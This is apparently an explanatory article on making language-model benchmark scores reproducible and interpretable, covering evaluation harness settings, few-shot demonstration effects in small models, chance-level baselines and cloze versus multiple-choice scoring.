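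Hugging Face had tested every model on the leaderboard with the same questions and software, and could have reproduced the results. But its scores weren't comparable with Meta's, although both were called MMLU. Volunteers then changed the harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. After the change, new MMLU scores from the harness weren't comparable with old ones either. According to Biderman and colleagues, versions of the harness before 0.4.0 scored MMLU on the text of the answers.

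### What the maintainers of the harness recommend

Drawing on three years of maintaining the harness, Biderman and colleagues compare the spread of evaluation methods to a game of telephone, in which each team reimplements a benchmark from an incomplete description of what the previous team did. Papers often say only that they follow the set-up of an earlier paper, which may not describe its own set-up fully.

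Biderman and colleagues ran into this with Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from Mistral AI. Mistral AI had published an ARC-Challenge score without documenting the prompt, as far as the researchers could tell. They tried several prompts and got 56.7% with the cloze form and 81.3% with the multiple-choice form. Only the multiple-choice results looked consistent with the published score, so they concluded that Mistral AI had probably used that form.

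Biderman and colleagues mainly recommend publishing the exact evaluation code. Researchers who can't do this should at least publish the full prompts, though prompts alone aren't enough to reproduce a score. Every paper should also report how the researchers normalised log-probabilities, how they extracted answers from generated text, and how much they adjusted the prompts, on which models and questions. Biderman and colleagues would like the field to agree on a reporting standard so that authors don't each decide what to report.

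The other recommendations are about interpretation. Authors should report how much scores vary, test models in conditions closer to real use, and read some of the individual answers. Reading answers can prevent a lot of wasted work. GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's 2022 model, scores 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze form and 26.5% in the multiple-choice form. When Biderman and colleagues read the model's answers, they found that it wasn't following the multiple-choice format. If that format had been the convention at the time, they say, they could easily have decided that their training data was worthless and spent many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

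With the harness, a researcher can change a prompt by editing one line of a task file, and can share the whole set-up by publishing that file with the harness version. But the harness is meant to run any benchmark in any way the user wants, and its defaults are only suggestions. Readers therefore can't tell most of the settings in this section from the sentence "we used lm-evaluation-harness".

### OLMES and olmo-eval

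OLMES, by contrast, prescribes every choice. Besides the demonstrations and normalisation rules, it specifies the exact prompt for each of ten benchmarks, the split and sample of questions, the token limit and the numerical precision. Gu and colleagues published the prompts and code with a reason for each decision. They argue that model developers didn't widely adopt earlier attempts at standardisation, including HELM and the leaderboard, partly because nobody had justified the choices. An evaluator can also apply the OLMES rules inside the harness.

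OLMES's most unusual rule is to test each model with both cloze and multiple-choice questions and keep the higher score. In the table of ARC-Challenge scores, Llama2-7B's 54.2% is therefore a cloze score and Llama2-13B's 67.3% a multiple-choice score. This lets a weak model and a strong one appear in the same column without penalising either for the form of the question, but the two numbers come from different tests. Keeping the higher of two noisy scores also inflates the result a little, mostly for models that do about equally well in both forms.

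A standard only helps if people use it. The IronLLM and L20-Edu-135M papers each use their own numbers of demonstrations, so their scores can't safely go in the same table. OLMES also covers only multiple-choice tasks.

Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a successor, *olmo-eval*, in June 2026 for teams that test a model repeatedly while building it. It stores every run, with its configuration and results, in the same structure. It can also compare two versions of a model question by question, and it prints a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it can reliably tell from noise.

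olmo-eval is closer to the harness than OLMES was in that it lets users define variants of a benchmark. An example in Ai2's announcement runs ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice form with three demonstrations, whereas OLMES prescribes five demonstrations and both forms, so an olmo-eval score is not necessarily an OLMES score. The variant's name, `arc_challenge:mc:3shot`, includes the two settings that caused the largest gaps above, so someone copying the score is less likely to leave them out.

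### What happens when someone reruns a published result

The most basic requirement for a score is that someone else can reproduce it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked on this with EvalEval, a research coalition that says it is hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the collaboration. The institute already had experience of the problem from Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for its evaluation software, Inspect AI. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) argues that such a collection needs systematic quality control and statistical care beyond what ordinary software projects require.

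*Every Eval Ever* is EvalEval's attempt to put all evaluation results into one format. Its standard record for a result has fields for who ran the test and for the model, settings and software they used. Converters turn the output of the harness, HELM and Inspect AI into this format. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. If two sources disagree, as they did about LLaMA-65B, the collection keeps both scores.

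Batzner and colleagues also used the collection to count what evaluators leave out, and found that 98% of entries don't say which platform ran the model. A few very large sources dominate that figure, but when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, an average of 73% of entries still omit the platform.

Batzner and colleagues then reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. Most of the large disagreements had little to do with the models:

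- On a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common. Both had used the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the recipe picked different ones.
- On a reasoning benchmark, the official records for a Pythia model contained only empty answers, which scored zero. In the rerun, the model wrote answers and got some of them right.
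- On a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, about 92% of the individual scores matched. Batzner and colleagues attribute the rest to random sampling of the generated text.

Random sampling during text generation doesn't affect log-likelihood scoring, but a change in the order of the training questions could. The harness uses a random seed to choose positions in the list of questions, so the same seed picks different demonstrations if the order changes. Reproducing a result therefore requires fixing the dataset version as well as the software version and the seed. Some smaller disagreements remained unexplained, and Batzner and colleagues point out that their records can reveal a mismatch without showing its cause if the original evaluator didn't save the details.

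### Why the same test can still be unfair

With a fixed harness, log-likelihood scoring on a fixed dataset should give the same score to anyone who uses the same model, task file, software and seeds, apart from the occasional near-tie. A fixed harness also helps with comparing models, because it removes differences in procedure. It doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, however, because one procedure can suit some models better than others. For example, testing GPT-NeoX-20B only in the multiple-choice form would have produced a repeatable score close to chance and ranked the model far too low.

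Several defaults in the harness have this kind of bias. When it measures perplexity on a long document, it cuts the text into separate pieces that fit the model's context window. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because the model can't see what came before. On a 4,500-token document, a model with a 2,048-token window has to start without context three times, but a model with an 8,192-token window does so only once. The model with the longer window gets a better perplexity even if it is no better at predicting text with the same context. Overlapping the pieces would reduce the bias, but it takes more compute, so EleutherAI decided against it.

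EleutherAI's preference for the procedures of people who train large models can also favour some developers. Biderman and colleagues defend it as practical because these developers are hard to influence, many don't release their models for others to test, and they are often the first to learn how to test a new kind of model. But these developers also choose procedures that suit their own models, which are mostly large, so the usual way of running MMLU may be wrong for a model with a few hundred million parameters.

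Fine-tuning a model to match a popular default prompt format can also raise its score without making it better at the task. Biderman and colleagues report that people did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, matching even the separators that particular harness versions put between parts of the prompt.

Treating every model identically may not be possible. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) retested major models with the same five demonstrations per subject and compared the results with the developers' own scores. It used the same prompts for every model except Anthropic's Claude. OLMES deliberately treats models differently by letting each use the question format on which it scores higher. A "fair" evaluation can therefore mean giving every model the same test or giving each its best chance, and a paper should state which definition it uses.

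### Why a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

A harness does not affect whether the questions measure what the researcher cares about, and EleutherAI deliberately takes no position on which benchmarks people should use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, examines construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Its recommendations include three steps that are not settings in the harness: defining that ability before building the test, choosing representative questions, and preparing for the possibility that models have seen the questions in training.

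After the MMLU fix, the Open LLM Leaderboard had a single procedure that matched the original code, but within about a year Hugging Face had to replace the benchmarks with harder ones in a second version. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the best models had reached baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some newer models showed signs of training on the test questions or very similar ones. The scores were repeatable but no longer reflected the models' general ability. Hugging Face has since archived the project.

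Hugging Face has replaced the central ranking with *Community Evals* (2026), in which benchmark datasets host their own leaderboards, anyone can submit a result, and a badge marks results that can be reproduced. The badge can't fix another problem described in the announcement, that models with excellent benchmark scores still fail at everyday tasks.

### What a paper has to state

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. For a log-likelihood score from the harness, the information needed to repeat the run fits in about ten lines. The entries below are invented.

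```
Model:           example-org/small-1b, revision 3f2a91c, bfloat16
Software:        lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.13, transformers 4.57
Task:            arc_challenge, task version 1.0, no local changes
Questions:       test split, all 1,172; dataset revision b81c0e4
Prompt:          cloze form, default template, no chat format
Demonstrations:  5, random from training split, seed 1234, 1 process
Context limit:   2,048 tokens, no prompts truncated
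Score:           acc_norm (per character), chosen before the run
Hardware:        one A100, batch size 16
Result:          34.1%, standard error 1.4 points, one run
Files:           task file, results and per-question log, published
```

If space is short, a paper should give the model revision, harness version, task name and version, number of demonstrations and choice of `acc` or `acc_norm` next to the score, and put the rest in an appendix. A paper that changes a task file must include the changed file, because the task name no longer identifies what was run. Authors who use their own software instead of the harness must publish the code, since no short list of settings can replace it.

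The published log is worth the extra storage. If a rerun gives 33.2% instead of 34.1%, a researcher can compare the two logs to see whether eleven close answers flipped or the runs used different demonstrations.

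## What do the examples in the prompt contribute when the model is small?

Knowing which demonstrations a run used matters only if they affect the answers. For large models they clearly do. Small models can use less of the prompt, so it helps to look at the parts of a demonstration separately.

### What a demonstration can supply

The 2-shot science prompt shown earlier has two solved examples, about magnets and green plants, followed by a test question about a puddle. The examples show the format (an answer after "Answer:"), the kind of answer to expect (a short phrase, not a letter or a number), and the topic (school science). They also pair each question with its right answer, and on some tasks these pairs reveal a rule that the model can apply to the test question.

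If the task were to give the last letter of a word, a few correct pairs would be enough to work out the rule. The science questions don't have a rule like that. Examples about paper clips and carbon dioxide don't imply that a puddle evaporates, so a model can only have learned this in training.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) measured how much each part of a demonstration matters by damaging the demonstrations in various ways. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. They scored every model in two ways. Direct scoring, which the harness normally uses, compares the probabilities of the answers given the question. Channel scoring compares the probabilities of the question given each answer. In the table, a label is the answer in a demonstration, such as "positive" or "negative".

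| Change to the demonstrations | What the prompt no longer shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| random labels | the rule | 0 to 5 points lower |
| random labels, and inputs from unrelated text | the rule and the topic | usually another 3 to 16 points lower |
| random English words as labels | the rule and the possible answers | another 5 to 16 points lower with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
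| only the inputs, or only the labels | the pairing of question and answer | about as low as without demonstrations, or lower |

The first row covers all the models. The other rows come from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter model given extra training to use demonstrations.

Random labels in the demonstrations lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks. These drops were surprisingly small, given that random labels would ruin ordinary training. Min and colleagues concluded that the models could already do the tasks and used the demonstrations mainly to identify which task to do.

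### Do the labels have to be right?

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for small models than the averages suggest. With direct scoring, three of the models, including GPT-J and the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, weren't significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets. Random labels can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. GPT-2 Large was also the only base model in the study with fewer than 6 billion parameters.

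*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) analyzes 17 classification datasets separately, using GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points on average for every percentage point of example labels that were wrong, so it would fall by about 15 points if half the labels were wrong. This rate was 0.8 on a hate-speech dataset, and it was below 0.1 mainly on tasks that the models could barely do even with correct labels.

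Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found the same pattern in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the log-probability of the right label, which can change even when the top answer stays the same. When a model did better than guessing with correct labels in the examples, random labels almost always lowered this log-probability. The drop tended to be bigger in larger models. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the drop was 0.03 for LLaMA-2 7B and 0.22 for LLaMA-2 70B.

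The researchers also tested a rule that no model could have seen in training. The models had to identify which of two members of the research team had written a private message, given other messages as demonstrations. The LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, so models of this size can learn a new rule from the prompt.

Demonstrations with random labels can provide most of the benefit of correctly labelled ones on some tasks. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had base models judge whether statements were true or false. On three datasets, two demonstrations with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled demonstrations. Correct labels still helped when the model judged solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, raising accuracy to about 68% with sixteen demonstrations, whereas accuracy with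 random labels peaked at about 61% with four. On a fourth dataset, about the gender of blog authors, the model did significantly worse with random labels than with no demonstrations.

These results cover only Llama 3.1 8B (for GSM8K) and Llama 3.1 70B (for the other datasets). Even the 8B model has at least eight times as many parameters as the models in the next experiment.

### Models with up to 1 billion parameters

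Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and tested them with different numbers of demonstrations. They used 14 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and 19 "function probes", which are small tasks where the model has to infer a rule from the demonstrations, such as writing a word in capitals or picking the first item in a list. In one version of the probes, they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations. The table gives average scores for the models trained on ordinary text.

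| Test | Demonstrations | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | 1 | 23.0% | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Standard benchmarks | 3 | 22.7% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| Function probes | 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| Function probes | 10 | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| Function probes | 10, answers shuffled | 5.4% | 9.0% | 17.4% |

On the standard benchmarks, going from one demonstration to three made almost no difference at any model size. The first demonstration may still provide most of the benefit by showing the format, but Sabry and Belz didn't run these tests without demonstrations. The models also scored near chance on many of the benchmarks. With three demonstrations, the 1B model scored 49.8% on WinoGrande and 27.8% on HellaSwag, so it had little relevant knowledge for a better prompt to bring out.

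The average also doesn't show a consistent drop on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The 1B model scored 15.1% with one demonstration and 13.2% with three. Sabry and Belz trained three more models of each size on text mixed with artificial repeated sequences, and all 12 models did worse on LAMBADA with three demonstrations than with one.

Demonstrations helped much more on the function probes, but only in the larger models. Going from one demonstration to ten added 1.2 points at 0.13B, 5.5 points at 0.5B and 10.2 points at 1B. Shuffling the answers reduced the 1B model's gain by 2.6 points, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on pairing inputs with the correct answers.

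On the capitals task, the 1B model's score rose from 4.4% with one demonstration to 54.8% with ten, and was still 49.3% after shuffling. The shuffled prompt still showed that the answers were words in capitals, which apparently accounted for most of the gain. Correct pairs mattered more for picking the first of three items, where the model scored 69.4% with ten correct demonstrations and 54.9% with shuffled ones.

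Sabry and Belz conclude that sensitivity to the pairs appears at 0.5B. The evidence is much clearer at 1B, where shuffling lowered the scores of all four models by 2.5 to 2.8 points. At 0.5B the drop was 0.2 to 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between seeds of about 1 point. Scores did not fall for any of the 0.13B models.

Induction heads are part of the mechanism behind this use of the prompt. They are a type of attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head finds its first appearance and makes the token that followed it more likely. When Sabry and Belz switched off the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction behaviour, the 1B model's probe score fell from 20.0% to 16.1%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads only reduced it to 19.2%.

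Even a small model trained on a great deal of data can fail to learn an unfamiliar rule from the examples in its prompt. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 100 rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits. They replaced the zeros and ones with other digits so that the models couldn't rely on examples familiar from training. With 128 demonstrations, every model above 0.6 billion parameters significantly beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the prompt. The 0.6-billion-parameter model didn't, although its training data contained 36 trillion tokens.

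The format mattered a lot here too. The 14-billion-parameter model copied the input correctly only 12.5% of the time in this unusual layout with no separator between input and output. Breslow and colleagues note that Qwen3 base models can easily learn to copy if the prompt uses arrows and line breaks. A model can therefore score low on such a test because the format is unfamiliar, even when the rule is trivial.

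### Shot curves up to 3 billion parameters

A shot curve plots a model's score against the number of demonstrations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* gives shot curves for models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. It compares ordinary models with "grown" models, which start training with four layers and add more by duplicating existing ones, and "looped" models, which run the same block of layers twice.

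The clearest curves are for GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution. The researchers used up to eight demonstrations for the 3B models and up to four for the smaller ones, which have shorter context windows. At 3B, the grown model's lead over the ordinary model increased with more demonstrations, reaching about 7 points with eight. The looped model also led, but its lead had almost disappeared by eight demonstrations. The number of demonstrations can therefore change how large an architecture's advantage looks.

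Part of the gain on GSM8K could come from format, since the demonstrations also show the answer format that the scorer accepts. A run with mismatched solutions in the demonstrations would help separate this effect from better reasoning, but the study doesn't include one.

The researchers also ran five multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged their chance-centred accuracy, which is 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect model. At 3B, the grown model beat the ordinary one on these benchmarks and on three other tasks that required written answers. The looped model's advantage was mostly on the written tasks.

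The error bands around the curves show the standard error over three demonstration seeds, which indicates how much a score depends on which examples the harness drew. Because the researchers trained each model only once, the bands can't show whether the grown model would score higher again after a second training run.

The curves also don't isolate the effect of size, because the 3B models were trained on 100 billion tokens of one data mixture and the 1.7B models on 419 billion tokens of another. With five fixed demonstrations, the ordinary 3B model averaged 61.3% across nine benchmarks, lower than the ordinary 1.7B model's 63.0%.

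### Choice, order and balance

In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) studied how much accuracy depends on which examples are in the prompt. They tested eight models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on eight datasets. In each of five trials, they drew a different set of 20 examples and arranged them in 20 random orders. For each order, they added the examples to the prompt one at a time and measured accuracy after each addition.

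On average, accuracy rose over the first eight demonstrations and then levelled off, as earlier studies had found. But within individual sequences, accuracy kept jumping up and down as far as the twentieth demonstration. The average curve is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the model will be with any one prompt.

A prompt with one demonstration has no order to vary, so any variation must come from the choice of example. For nearly all models and datasets, accuracy was well above the zero-shot score with some examples and well below it with others. Comparing zero-shot with a single 1-shot prompt could therefore suggest either that a demonstration helps or that it hurts, depending on the example.

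The order matters because demonstrations don't all influence a model equally. Five demonstrations can be arranged in 120 orders, each producing a different prompt. Kossen and colleagues changed the labelling rule partway through the prompt and found that the examples closest to the test question had the most influence. However, these experiments don't isolate the effect of order on models below 1 billion parameters.

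The balance of labels can also vary widely by chance. If half the available examples have the answer "yes" and half have "no", a random draw of five will contain at least four of the same answer 37.5% of the time. A model that tends to repeat the most common answer in the prompt would then give that answer more often. But imbalance doesn't always matter. Shrivastava and colleagues got similar results when they drew random labels independently instead of making exactly half of them "True". Their models were much larger, so small models may be more sensitive to imbalance.

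Scores vary much more between seeds on some benchmarks than on others. When Sabry and Belz tested their 0.13B model with five demonstrations and six seeds, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.3 points on MMLU, 0.5 on PIQA and 4.6 on BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no". For one of the models trained on artificial sequences, the standard deviation on BoolQ was 6.9 points.

The paper describes the seeds as demonstration seeds, but the normal harness procedure can't produce so much variation on the full benchmark. The harness draws new demonstrations for every question, so good and bad draws mostly cancel out. Over BoolQ's 3,270 questions, independent draws give a standard deviation of at most √(0.25 / 3,270), or 0.9 points. The rest of the variation must have another cause, such as many questions sharing one prompt, a smaller sample of questions, or differences between training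 runs. In the same paper's 3-shot runs, the standard deviation on BoolQ was 1 point or less for 11 of the 12 models.

### Fixed or random demonstrations?

Researchers can remove this variation by using the same hand-picked examples every time, as OLMES does. This is useful for tracking a model during training, because a change in the score can't come from a change in the examples.

The disadvantage is that the result then depends on one prompt. Suppose two models are equally good on average across all possible prompts, but the five chosen demonstrations happen to give one of them a 2-point lead. Every rerun will reproduce that lead, and nothing in the results will show that it comes from the prompt. The standard error that the harness prints doesn't include the variation between prompts either.

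When the harness draws demonstrations at random, the score of a single run varies with the seed, and some questions get poor demonstrations. But the harness draws again for each question, so a run on HellaSwag averages over about 10,000 different prompts. This brings the score closer to what the model would achieve with a typical prompt, and running a few more seeds shows how stable it is. Drawing one random prompt for the whole benchmark is the worst option, because the score then depends on a single prompt that nobody has checked.

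Choosing examples for their performance may not help either. Schoch and Ji tried this with Llama2-13B on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. They picked the six examples with the highest average accuracy in earlier trials. These gave stable results above the zero-shot score, but randomly chosen examples did better whenever the prompt contained more than one example. This is only one model and one dataset, but it shows that a prompt can give stable results without giving the most accurate ones.

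A reasonable policy is to use fixed demonstrations for routine tracking, and random ones with several seeds before claiming that one model learns better from examples than another. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses fixed OLMES demonstrations for general benchmarks and random ones for the shot curves. The grown models beat the ordinary ones by 1.3 to 2.4 points on the nine general benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the grown 3B model's lead on the shot curves comes from a lucky prompt, although the two sets of tasks only partly overlap.

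### Learning from context or knowledge from training?

For base models with up to about 1 billion parameters, a few-shot score on the usual benchmarks mostly measures knowledge from training that the format helps bring out. Most of these benchmarks test facts or everyday judgement, which a model can't learn from a handful of other questions. The function probes show that a 1B model can learn something from correct pairs, but most of the gain remains after shuffling. At 0.13B, there is no sign that the pairs matter.

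A few-shot score can also rise without the model getting better at using context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* tracks models' scores on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations during training. It also tracks their use of context, measured by how much better they predict tokens around position 500 of a text than around position 50, where they have less context. The few-shot score rose while the advantage at later positions shrank, because the models improved more at predicting early tokens.

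The balance between context and memory can also differ between architectures. In one experiment, small networks were trained to label images and could either use examples in the context or memorise the labels. They learned to use the examples early in training, but gradually lost some of this ability as they memorised more. Grown and looped networks kept more of it than an ordinary network of the same depth. Two language models could therefore get the same few-shot score, one by using the examples and the other by relying more on memory, and the first might do much better on a task with an unfamiliar rule.

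Two extra runs can help tell these cases apart. A zero-shot run shows how much the demonstrations add, and a run with shuffled answers shows how much of that depends on correct pairs. Both are easy to set up in the harness. But if the model is close to chance even with correct demonstrations, all three scores will be about the same, regardless of what the model can learn from context.

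## What does a score near chance show?

Small models often score within a few points of chance. Such a model may have learned nothing that helps with the questions, or it may have learned something that the test format doesn't bring out. Before deciding which, it makes sense to check whether the score differs from chance by more than random variation, since random guessing rarely scores exactly the expected 25% or 50%.

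### How far a guesser strays from chance level

Suppose a program picks an option at random for each of n questions and is right with probability p each time. Each question adds 1 or 0 to its total, with a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent guesses add up, so the total has a variance of np(1 − p). The accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard deviation of the guesser's accuracy is therefore

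√( p(1 − p) / n )

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions with four options each, so the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of random guessers would score between 22.5% and 27.5%. On a test of 100 questions with two options each, the standard deviation is 5 points, and about 95% would score between 40% and 60%. A score of 58% on the smaller test is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a score of 29% on ARC-Challenge.

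The distance from chance in standard deviations shows how hard it would be to get the score by guessing. It doesn't show how much the model knows, because it grows with the number of questions. Chance-centred accuracy is better for that:

(accuracy − chance level) ÷ (100% − chance level) × 100

This is 0 at chance level, 100 for a perfect score and negative below chance. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance level. Solving for k gives the formula above. The result is only a rough measure of knowledge, because a real model can also rule out two options and pick at random between the others.

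The table applies both calculations to Pythia-1B's OLMES scores, using the number of questions that Gu and colleagues actually ran.

| Benchmark | Questions run | Score | Chance level | Guesser's standard deviation | Distance from chance, in standard deviations | Chance-centred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1,000 | 63.4% | 25% | 1.4 | 28.0 | 51.2 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 68.9% | 50% | 1.6 | 12.0 | 37.8 |
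| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 48.0% | 25% | 1.4 | 16.8 | 30.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 40.4% | 25% | 1.9 | 8.0 | 20.5 |
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 56.8% | 50% | 1.6 | 4.3 | 13.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 31.4% | 25% | 1.3 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 31.2%* | 25% | 0.4 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 52.7% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

*Every question weighted equally. OLMES weights every subject equally, which gives 31.1%.

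Pythia-1B's raw score is 5.5 points higher on PIQA than on ARC-Easy, but its chance-centred accuracy is 13 points lower on PIQA. Its MMLU and WinoGrande scores are both poor, but only the MMLU score is clearly above guessing, because MMLU has eleven times as many questions. On WinoGrande, about 3% of random guessers would do at least as well as Pythia-1B.

Centring doesn't make a score more reliable. It multiplies the noise and the score's distance from chance by the same factor, which is 2 for questions with two answer options and 4/3 for questions with four.

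### Always answering "yes"

Pythia-1B's BoolQ score is 4.3 standard deviations above 50% in the table, but it is about 5 points below the majority-answer baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) took yes/no questions from Google searches and paired each with a Wikipedia passage. "Yes" is the right answer to 62.17% of the questions in the validation split, from which OLMES draws its sample.

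Chance level is still 50%, since a random guesser gets half the questions right whatever the balance of answers. Pythia-1B's score is no evidence that it can use the passages, even though it isn't guessing at random. Of the four smallest models that Gu and colleagues tested, only StableLM2-1.6B, with 82.3%, clearly beats the majority-answer baseline. TinyLlama-1.1B gets 63.6%, which is within one standard error of that baseline.

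OLMo-1B scores 37.9% on BoolQ in the multiple-choice form, which is more than 7 standard deviations below 50%. The model probably chooses "no" almost every time, since always choosing "no" would score 37.8%. This is a simpler explanation than the model finding the right answers and reversing them.

The same imbalance probably explains why per-character scoring helps on BoolQ, since it favours "yes", which is one letter longer than "no". It raises Pythia-1B's cloze score from 56.6% to 61.1%, close to the score for always answering "yes". PMI scoring lowers the cloze score to 41.0%, which would happen if it pushed most answers towards "no". Counting the "yes" and "no" answers in the question logs that the harness can save would settle this.

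Even a score in the mid-60s wouldn't prove that a model had compared the question with the passage. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on BoolQ, it reached 64.5% with only the questions and 66.7% with only the passages. A base model with five demonstrations has much less opportunity to pick up patterns that predict the answer from one part alone, but a score a few points above 62% would still be weak evidence that it had used both.

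Most of the other benchmarks don't have this problem. Gu and colleagues note that correct answers in the OLMES benchmarks are generally balanced across the letters, so a model that always picks the same letter won't score much above chance.

### The best of many guessers

Researchers often test many prompts on the same questions and report the best score, but the best of several random guessers also usually scores above chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the best score from t prompts with the expected best score from t random guessers, which they call the maximum random baseline.

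Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n questions right. If the guessers are independent, all t of them get at most k right with probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best one gets exactly k is F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ, so the baseline is

(1/n) × Σ k · [ F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ ], summed over k from 0 to n

A single random guesser scores at chance on average. On 100 two-option questions, the best of 20 guessers averages about 59%, and Yauney and Mimno give 66% for the best of 1,000. On a larger test, the best score stays much closer to chance. With 1,000 questions, even the best of 10,000 guessers averages less than 57%.

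Suppose a model scores 60% on the 100-question test. A single guesser would do at least that well 3% of the time. If 60% was the best result from 20 prompts, it should be compared with the best of 20 guessers, who would reach 60% about 44% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. For every model and task, they tried up to 200 choices of demonstrations and kept the best. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255, or 22%, it didn't beat the maximum random baseline. Five of the tasks account for 51 of these 56 cases. One of the five has 100 questions with five options each, so a single random guesser would average 20%, while the best of 200 would average about 31%.

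The best prompt beat chance on new questions 73% of the time. Predictions of whether it would do so were right 82% of the time when based on ordinary chance and 79% when based on the maximum random baseline. But predictions based on the maximum random baseline, which is stricter, were less often wrong in expecting success, so passing it was better evidence that a prompt would beat chance on new questions.

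The problem is smaller when the models are good at the task or the test is large. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed results from two other research teams, 3% to 10% of the scores above ordinary chance failed the stricter test. Readers usually can't do this check themselves. In a random sample of 20 papers on few-shot prompting from a 2023 conference, three reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of prompts.

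Answers from different prompts aren't independent, since the prompts go to the same model and tend to produce some of the same answers. When prompts are similar, a near-chance model gets fewer separate tries than there are prompts, so the baseline may be too strict, and a score below it doesn't prove that the model is guessing.

OLMES uses a fixed prompt, which avoids most of this problem, but it keeps the better of two scores for each benchmark. If the two scores were independent, the 3% for Pythia-1B on WinoGrande would rise to about 5.5%.

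### One question in two forms

Suppose that a score really is no better than guessing. The model may still know the answers, because a test can demand a skill that has nothing to do with the subject. The question about the puddle shows how. In the multiple-choice form (MCF), the prompt for it ends like this:

```
Question: A puddle disappears on a sunny afternoon. What happened to the water?
 A. It froze
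 B. It evaporated
 C. It melted
 D. It rusted
Answer:
```

The harness compares the probabilities of " A", " B", " C" and " D". In the cloze form (CF), "Answer:" comes directly after the question in the prompt, and the harness compares the probabilities of the four answer texts instead.

A model trained on many sentences about puddles drying in the sun will tend to make " It evaporated" likely after the cloze prompt. In the multiple-choice form, the model also has to match the right answer to its letter and predict that letter. A model that can't do this may give " B" the same probability whatever answer is next to it, and its score will then be about 25% even if it would complete every cloze prompt on the subject correctly.

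Gu and colleagues ran both forms on 15 base models, with five demonstrations each time. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, MCF | ARC-Challenge, CF | ARC-Easy, MCF | ARC-Easy, CF | HellaSwag, MCF | HellaSwag, CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 63.4 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.3 | 38.6 | 25.4 | 68.3 | 24.6 | 65.2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 24.3 | 69.5 | 26.2 | 60.8 |
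| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 75.3 | 52.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 27.0 | 78.9 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
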